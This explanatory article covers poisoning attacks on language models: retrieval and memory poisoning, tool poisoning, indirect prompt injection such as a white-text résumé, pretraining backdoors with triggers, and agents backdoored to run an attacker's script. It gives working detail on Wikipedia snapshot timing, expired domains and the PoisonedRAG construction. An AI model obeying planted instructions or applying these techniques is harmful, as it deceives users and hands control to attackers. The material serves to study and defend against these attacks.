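# Poisoning through retrieval and agent data: how attackers reach language models after training

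## What a deployed language model reads, and where an attacker can write

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. It also depends on its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces an answer, including instructions, retrieved documents, saved notes and the results of other programs.

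Poisoning means planting data where a model will take it in. The older kind, training-set poisoning, plants it in the training data, so the harm ends up in the weights. Newer kinds target the data a model reads after deployment. Companies now connect models to search engines, file stores, mailboxes and notes from earlier conversations, and an attacker who can write to any of these can change what the model does without changing its weights.

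The difference matters most when an operator has to remove a false claim. Training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time over a vast collection of text, so a claim learned in training is spread over many weights, and nobody can remove it by deleting one of them. If the claim is in a document in the model's context, the operator can delete the document, and the next answer will be free of it as long as no copy survives somewhere else that the model reads.

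A language model receives data and instructions together in its context, as one run of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many security holes in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

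### One question through a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches texts relevant to a question from a collection, called the retrieval corpus, and places them in the model's context before the model answers. A town library could run a chatbot this way.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the library's documents into passages, often a few hundred words each, because a whole handbook covers too many subjects to match any one question well. A second, smaller model called an encoder then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. The encoder has been trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The operator stores the vectors in a database.

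When a visitor asks a question, the encoder turns the question into a vector too, and a component called the retriever scores every passage against it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is a passage and $E$ is the encoder. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. (Some systems skip the division, and some use one encoder for questions and another for passages.) The retriever keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores, known as the top $k$, and the language model $M$ answers from them:

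$$R_k(q,D)=\underset{d\in D}{\operatorname{top-}k}\; s(q,d), \qquad \text{answer}=M\big(p,\,q,\,R_k(q,D)\big)$$

where $D$ is the corpus and $p$ stands for the operator's standing instructions.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses made-up vectors of two numbers, each of length 1, so that the sum fits on one line. The question is "When does the Harlow library close on Fridays?", its vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the corpus holds four passages.

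| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Opening hours: Friday, 9 a.m. to 6 p.m." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| B. "The library does not open on public holidays." | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| C. "The library building dates from 1911." | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| D. "On Fridays the Harlow library closes at 3 p.m." | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |

An attacker wrote passage D but did not edit or remove any honest passage. Without D, and with $k=2$, the model receives A and B and answers 6 p.m. Adding D displaces B, so the model receives D and A, which contradict each other. With $k=1$, it receives only D.

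The score measures how similar a passage is to the question, not whether it is true. D scores higher than the real timetable because its wording follows the question more closely. For the attack to succeed, the model must also base its answer on D rather than on any legitimate text retrieved with it. The damage is also limited, because in a corpus of millions of passages, D would be retrieved only for questions close to this one.

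### One task through an agent

An agent is a system in which a language model works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results to complete a task. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt, extracts a function name and inputs from its reply, runs the function, and puts the result into the next prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it also keeps some state from one turn to the next.

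Suppose a clerk types "Pay this month's invoice from the caterer." Before the model produces a word, the software assembles its context. This includes the operator's instructions and a description of each available tool, which gives the tool's name, purpose and expected inputs. It also includes any relevant notes from agent memory, the text that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Outside text has therefore already entered through the tool descriptions and the saved memory.

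The model then calls a search tool to find the company's payment rules and gets passages from a retrieval corpus. It calls the mailbox tool and gets the caterer's email, a tool result written by someone outside the company. It calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number and gets a confirmation. Finally, it saves a note of the caterer's account number for next month.

Now suppose the email was forged and the account number belongs to a thief. The payment goes to the thief, even if the email contains no instructions. Next month's payment does too, because the account number is now in memory, and deleting the email doesn't remove it from there.

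The clerk's own request and the operator's instructions are normally out of an outsider's reach. The other entry points are not.

| Where text enters | When | Who can normally write there |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | When the system searches a corpus | Staff with editing rights; applicants or customers whose files the system indexes; for a web corpus, anyone who can publish a page |
| Tool results | After each call | Whoever supplies the data behind the tool, such as any sender of email or owner of a web page, and whoever runs the tool |
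| Tool descriptions | Usually before the first step | The tool's developer, and anyone able to change or replace what the developer publishes |
| Saved memory | At the start of, or during, later sessions | The user and the agent, and through the agent anyone whose text it was reading when it saved the note |

Some of these sources are easier for outsiders to write to than they look. Server logs, for instance, record what strangers send, even though they seem like internal data. *Data poisoning*, an overview by the security vendor Vectra AI, reports a technique that researchers disclosed at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026. They put text into log fields that an AI agent later read while sorting through alerts, and the agent acted on it. Their success rate against one coding agent was 90%. Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions, which a user may never see. Many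 agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside servers, and Chu points out that an agent cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one if the hidden instructions are in the description.

How long planted text keeps working depends on where it is stored. Chu sorts attacks into four classes: those that work within a single model call, those that work within a session, those that persist across sessions through memory, and those embedded in weights or training data. The benchmarks in that survey, which covers work up to April 2026, test only the first two classes. Measured results therefore lean towards short-lived attacks, and numbers are harder to find for an attack that waits three weeks in a memory file.

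### The words for the attacks

Three of the terms refer to where the planted material sits. Retrieval poisoning means planting texts in a retrieval corpus so that the retriever fetches them and they change the answer. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to save false facts or instructions. Tool poisoning means planting instructions or false data in the tools an agent uses, including their descriptions.

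Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, is defined by what the material contains. The attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read on someone else's behalf. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in.) *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, gives an example. A job applicant submits a résumé with white text on a white background telling the model to recommend the candidate. The recruiter sees an ordinary résumé, but the screening system extracts all the text. When the recruiter later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the model follows the hidden instruction.

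That résumé is both retrieval poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Passage D in the library example is only retrieval poisoning, because it contains a false claim but no instructions.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, is present. The idea comes from training-set poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* explains that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A system whose model has clean weights can also have a backdoor if its retriever fetches a planted text only when the question contains a certain phrase.

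Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. An attack is white-box if the attacker can inspect the internals of the targeted component, and black-box otherwise. In a RAG system, these labels apply to each component separately, because an operator may pair a publicly downloadable encoder with a language model that only its maker can inspect. The same attack is then white-box against the retriever and black-box against the language model.

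Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, and it is the number most easily misread. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions. The planted text reaches the top $k$ for 90 of them, and the system gives the attacker's answer to 60. The success rate is 90% at retrieval and 60% at the answer, or 67% if only the questions for which the text was retrieved are counted. All three figures are accurate, but comparing one paper's retrieval rate with another's answer rate would be worthless. In Chu's survey, for example, an attack called MINJA, which plants entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, has a success rate of 98.2%. That is the rate at which the entries got into memory, which is measured separately from whether they later affected what the agent did.

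### How official taxonomies class them

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can carry out what they call data poisoning, while one who controls resources, meaning documents or web pages that a model will ingest at run time, can carry out indirect prompt injection. The other two capabilities they list are querying the model and modifying it. The distinction between training data and resources is clear, but it oddly makes "knowledge base poisoning" a type of indirect prompt injection. Their report puts PoisonedRAG, an experiment that planted false texts in a retrieval corpus, in that category.

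There is a case for treating planted lies and planted commands together, because an operator who wants to keep strangers from writing to a corpus has the same job either way. But several of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list for indirect prompt injection either filter instructions out of third-party data or tell the model to disregard them. These defences would miss a false statement such as "On Fridays the Harlow library closes at 3 p.m.", because it contains no instruction.

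MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, classifies these attacks differently in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *RAG Poisoning* covers malicious content in any data that a RAG system indexes, explicitly including false or misleading information as well as hidden instructions. Poisoning an agent's memory falls under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers planting text earlier in the same conversation. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with a tool that the agent already uses, by changing its description or parameters, adding hidden logic or redirecting its output. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers planting content where a tool will fetch it, without changing the tool itself.

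These entries overlap. An agent that searches a company's files by calling a search tool fits both the RAG entry and the tool-data entry, which have nearly identical definitions. But according to Vectra AI, the July 2026 release of ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning as a technique separate from all of them. The release also grades how far each technique has got in practice. Tool poisoning and training data poisoning have the top grade, "Realized", while RAG poisoning and agent context poisoning are "Demonstrated" and tool data poisoning is only "Feasible". The release lists no countermeasures for tool poisoning.

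An earlier edition of OWASP's list of ten main risks for language-model applications had an entry called "Training Data Poisoning" (OWASP's *LLM03*). The 2025 edition renamed it "Data and Model Poisoning" and defined it as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. The same edition deals with RAG directly in a separate entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, although the mention of embedding, the step that turns text into vectors, could seem to cover a retrieval corpus too. The résumé with the white text appears in the separate entry, under the title "Data Poisoning". Under NIST's scheme it would be indirect prompt injection, and prompt injection is the first entry on OWASP's own list.

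In its 2025 entry on poisoning, OWASP recommends storing information from users in a vector database, so that operators can adjust it without retraining the model. This is sound advice for protecting the model's weights, but it also puts the users' text where a retriever will fetch it.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, with input from more than 100 security researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by a co-lead of that work, summarises the entries. The sixth treats the poisoning of RAG stores, memory and context windows as a single risk, which ATLAS splits in two. Poisoned tools come under the fourth entry, on supply chains. Instructions hidden in PDFs, emails or RAG content can also count under the first, on hijacking an agent's goals. The sixth entry is called "Memory & Context Injection" on two of the slides, one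 of them marked as a release candidate, but "Memory & Context Poisoning" on another slide and in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026).

The schemes classify the same planted items as follows. Where an official list has no matching example, the placement is based on the list's definitions.

| What the attacker plants | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | MITRE (ATLAS) | OWASP (2025 lists) |
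|---|---|---|---|
| False document in a training set | Data poisoning | Training data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| False fact in a retrieval corpus | Indirect prompt injection | RAG poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses; memory and context poisoning |
| Hidden instruction in a retrieval corpus | Indirect prompt injection | RAG poisoning | The same two, plus prompt injection and agent goal hijack |
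| False note in agent memory | No class of its own | Agent context poisoning | Memory and context poisoning |
| Altered tool description | No class of its own | Agent tool poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |

In August, OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications with an edition that draws on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is still first, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. Data and model poisoning has slipped from fourth to fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses from eighth to ninth. These rankings don't show how often data poisoning happens, and nobody seems to have that figure. Vectra AI looked for one in reports from the World Economic Forum, the SANS Institute, Stanford and several market-research firms, and found none. Anyone trying to measure it would first have to decide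 whether the white-text résumé counts as data poisoning.

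## The point of comparison: 250 poisoned documents in pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, most of it copied from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can try to plant text there for a developer to collect. Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the kind described below.

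In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They found that poisoning a model takes a roughly constant number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. About 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

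### Building and measuring the backdoor

To make a poisoned document, the researchers took up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary text from a public collection. They added a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary list, producing gibberish in a mix of languages and symbols. One of Anthropic's examples starts with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate and turns to nonsense after the trigger.

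The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish when it reads a trigger. An attacker could use this to make a model useless on certain websites by putting the trigger on pages the model will retrieve.

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using a fixed amount of computation well. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

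They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict token by token:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the text, and $P$ is the probability of each token given those before it. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

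The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and the table shows their share of each standard training set. The last column comes from Anthropic's chart, so its figures are approximate.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share that was poison | Rise in perplexity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
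| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

"Near-constant" is a fair description, although the smallest model showed about half the effect of the others and learned the backdoor later in training. With 500 documents, the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

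In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different behaviour: switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

The same held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to make the model switch language in over 80% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. Fine-tuning data usually comes from sources closer to the developer than web text does, but outsiders may supply some of it, including contractors and whoever produced the recordings of agents that a developer reuses as examples.

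### How a document becomes part of the weights

At each training step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a batch of text. The training algorithm then nudges the weights, written $\theta$, in the direction that would have made the real next tokens more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. In a poisoned document, the tokens after the trigger are random, so the model does best by spreading its probability over the whole vocabulary. Training on each poisoned document pushes the weights towards doing that after the trigger. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to reverse the change. That is probably part of why 20 times as much clean text did so little to weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that another reason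 may be that larger models learn from fewer examples.

Once training is over, the backdoor stays in the model even if the attacker or a moderator takes down the poisoned web pages.

This also makes the attack slow. The planted text has to be online when the developer's crawler visits or when the developer downloads the dataset. The developer then filters the text and trains, fine-tunes and tests the model. An outsider can't try the trigger until the model is released. The attacker can rehearse on a small model, but that won't show what the developer's filters will remove. If the attack fails, the attacker has to wait for the next model to try again. With the library chatbot, by contrast, an attacker could add a passage and test it as soon as the system had indexed it.

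Anthropic argues that the order of events in pretraining poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Getting text into the training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set, which an outsider can't do. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already described two ways an outsider might get documents in.

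One attack uses expired domains. Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and whoever buys one can serve new pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that \$60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. They bought six domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images made an image model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

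The other way in is Wikipedia, and it matters more for language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. When the study was done, the snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when the process would reach article $i$:

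$$\hat t_i \approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start time of the current snapshot, and the two times in brackets come from the previous one. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. An edit made just before the snapshot captures the page stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, after allowing for timing errors and the speed of reverts. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits to test this, and they expected account bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles, far more than 250.

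Both vulnerabilities have remedies. A dataset's publisher can release a cryptographic hash of each file, a kind of fingerprint that lets downloaders reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now have these hashes. The check also rejects harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Wikipedia can hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick, and found none.

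Wikipedia is a small part of recent training sets. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked at comment sections instead. Of about 182,000 pages in a public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers swapped in their own text on copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the filters for language and quality:

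$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final set has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need to get comments onto about 6,300 of them, provided that the crawler visits them all.

The real number may be higher, for two reasons. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, where no moderator or spam filter could block their comments. Those comments also averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents.

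Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The attack that Souly and colleagues measured used gibberish, so it would probably fail against a developer who rewrites all of the training text.

Seven months before the 250-document result, Vassilev and colleagues wrote in their NIST taxonomy that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs control over training. They were writing about predictive systems such as spam filters. The real cases they list include Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter, both of which kept learning from what people sent them. But in their chapter on generative models, they write that data poisoning "may be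 practical" because it takes only a small part of the dataset.

The new count supports the second statement without refuting the first. It shows that an attacker needs very little text, but it doesn't make that text any easier to get into the training data. Anthropic says of its own result that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the data, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues' estimate concerns access, so it challenges NIST's view more directly.

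### What survives later training

The models in the main 250-document experiment went through neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example conversations, nor a second stage such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. They usually apply SFT, and often a second stage as well.

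Zhang, Rando and colleagues did test this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through both stages with clean data. They tested four attacks separately.

| Attack | What the poison taught the model | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
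| Denial of service | To answer with gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | To repeat its prompt, including private text | Yes | Survived, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Belief manipulation | To prefer one product, or a false fact, over another | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
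| Jailbreak | To comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack survived even when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. That is a little over twice what the 250 documents contain. So the simplest attack needed roughly the same amount of text in both studies, though Zhang and colleagues used short chats and would have needed far more than 250 of them.

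Souly and colleagues ran their own persistence tests on the models that switch to German. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't explain the pattern from three cases.

The researchers got much better results with a more targeted treatment, fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. This brought the attack's success rate on Pythia almost to zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. This was an easy test for the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and trained the model to do the opposite.

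The same reasoning may explain why the jailbreak backdoor failed. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and that backdoor was meant to undo those refusals. But ordinary fine-tuning has no examples that teach a model not to write gibberish after a strange word.

Graf and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. They planted a preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison made a model with 1.3 billion parameters favour the chosen company 19 percentage points more often. SFT on general chat and safety data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

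### From gibberish to commands on a user's machine

Souly and colleagues made models output gibberish, which is only a nuisance, and left open whether more complex behaviour would take more poison. They suggested testing hijacked agents, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did so a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, which changes the attack without changing the model's weights.

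Most earlier poisoned data imitated chat transcripts. Hu and colleagues also wrote documents that look like ordinary technical prose and state the rule directly, such as a programmer's note saying that a certain file path requires a certain installation step. These documents worked better than the imitation transcripts in most of their tests. One of their triggers was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths appear on that company's machines anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to plant the trigger after the model's release.

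With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, even after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a model that produced it in 8% of attempts would score about 93%. An 8% rate is still alarming for an agent that someone uses all day. With a rare string of punctuation marks as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

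This is much worse than gibberish, but it also took much more poison. The 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues went as low as 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents. At that level, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was still above zero. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the study can't show whether the poison needed for this behaviour stays constant as training sets grow.

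The largest gap in the evidence is model size. The 2026 follow-ups tested more harmful behaviour and more realistic attack routes, but on models smaller than the largest one from 2025. None of these studies went above 13 billion parameters, far below the leading commercial models. Their results also conflict on how size affects vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable after fine-tuning, while Graf and colleagues found them less vulnerable. This may be because the behaviours tested were very different, one a triggered command and the other a general preference.

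### Getting the poison out

If a developer discovers the 250 documents after releasing a model, the sure remedy is to train again without them, at the full cost of pretraining. Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model hardly helps, because if the documents are placed randomly in the training data, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through.

Methods that need less computation than retraining adjust the existing weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe approximate unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of chosen records and gives weaker guarantees than retraining. It is usually used to honour people's requests to delete their data, and it requires knowing which records to cancel. They also mention searching inside the model for the features that carry a backdoor. Another option is further fine-tuning on harmless examples, sometimes combined with removing suspicious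 parts of the network, but Souly and colleagues caution that this can be ineffective for large models.

It is also hard to check whether any of this has worked, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Zhang and colleagues likewise couldn't distinguish models poisoned to produce gibberish from clean ones by the perplexity of their answers when the trigger was absent.

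## Five false texts among millions: the PoisonedRAG experiment

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how little text an attacker has to plant in a retrieval corpus to change a system's answers. They planted five short texts per question in corpora of millions of texts, and in most of their tests the system gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

### Two conditions for a planted text

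The attacker picks some questions and a false answer to each. The attacker can add texts to the corpus, but can't read, edit or delete what is already there, and can't query the language model or see inside it. In the notation of the library example, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big[M\big(p,\,q_i,\,R_k(q_i,\,D\cup\Gamma)\big)=a_i\Big]$$

Here $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are the chosen questions, $a_i$ is the false answer to $q_i$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts. The bracket equals 1 when the system answers $a_i$ and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate at the answer stage.

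An attacker can't solve this directly. The usual way to maximise such a function is to follow its gradient, which would take access to the model's weights and to the corpus. Words also can't change by tiny amounts, as weights can. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with two simpler conditions on each planted text $P$:

$$P\in R_k(q_i,\,D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M(p,\,q_i,\,\{P\})=a_i$$

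The first is the retrieval condition: $P$ must be in the top $k$ for the question. This is necessary because a text that the retriever never fetches can't affect the answer. The second is the generation condition: the model must give the false answer when $P$ is the only text it has. This is a rule of thumb, which assumes that a text that works alone will often work when other texts are retrieved with it.

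The conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer, while a convincing false story may share too few words with the question to rank high enough to be retrieved. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts and joined them, $P=S\oplus I$, with $S$ for retrieval and $I$ for generation.

Their example is the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, as the false answer. To get $I$, they gave GPT-4 the question and the false answer and asked for a passage of about 30 words that would lead to that answer. It produced a short news item in which Cook leaves Apple in 2024 to run OpenAI. They then had a model answer the question from that passage alone. If the answer wasn't Tim Cook, they generated another, up to 50. On average, they needed between one and three passages.

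In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and $S$ is a copy of the question. The finished text is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" followed by the news item.

In the white-box version, the attacker can inspect the retriever's encoders. This is realistic when an operator uses a public retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX did by default. The attacker then looks for the opening that brings the whole text closest to the question:

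$$S=\underset{S'}{\arg\max}\;\operatorname{sim}\big(E_q(q),\,E_d(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

where $E_q$ and $E_d$ are the encoders for questions and for passages. A method called HotFlip starts from the question and swaps tokens, using the encoder's gradient to estimate which swap would raise the score most. This took about 26 seconds per text, and the result no longer reads like English. For a question about who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme, the optimised opening contains the string "wrote mission discussed song". A fluent false claim about the composer John Williams comes after it.

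### What the experiment measured

Zou and colleagues used three standard sets of questions, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on web pages. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one article. From each set, they took 100 closed questions, each with one short factual answer, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They attacked ten questions at a time, with five planted texts per question. The retriever, Contriever, fetched five texts ($k=5$), and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

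| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Planted share of the five retrieved (black-box) | False answers, black-box | False answers, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 90% |

Access to the retriever's internals didn't help the attack much. Copying the question into the planted texts already got nearly all of them into the top five results, and the researchers suspect that HotFlip's word swaps sometimes muddled the texts' meaning.

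The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system's answer contained the words of the false answer, which can slightly overstate the success rate. When they read the Natural Questions answers themselves, the rate rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2 but fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. One planted text set its claim about *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music in that universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours, and the automatic check counted this as a success.

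Five texts are about 0.0002% of a corpus of 2.7 million, but that percentage hardly matters because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the same question. A corpus ten times larger may not contain many more of those. When the researchers used 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack also took a roughly fixed number of documents, but the model had to learn from those documents, whereas in PoisonedRAG the retriever selects them.

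The planted share of the retrieved texts matters much more. On Natural Questions, the model gave the false answer 48% of the time when one of the five retrieved texts was planted, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Retrieving more texts dilutes the poison, but the attack still worked 41% of the time on HotpotQA with $k=50$, when planted texts made up only about a tenth of what the model received.

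The attack is also narrow, which makes it hard to notice. When the researchers asked the system poisoned with black-box texts 1,000 other questions, it retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tested the system on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong. To find and delete the planted texts, someone has to spot a wrong answer and check the texts retrieved for it, and RAG systems give wrong answers for many other reasons.

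The eight language models in the study, which included GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. They were also following the operator's instructions, which told them to answer from the retrieved texts and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. Retrieval is meant to supply facts that changed after a model's training ended, such as the name of a company's chief executive. A model that ignored every document that contradicted its training would be safe from this attack, but it couldn't report such changes.

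### Testing each half alone

Zou and colleagues tested whether both conditions matter by planting texts that met only one, again five per question. The table gives the share of false answers.

| What they planted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Gibberish optimised for the retriever | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
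| An instruction to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question plus the false passage (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The retriever fetched nearly all the texts in the first two rows, but they contained nothing the model could use to answer. The false passage alone supplied an answer, but on Natural Questions the retriever fetched only about half the copies.

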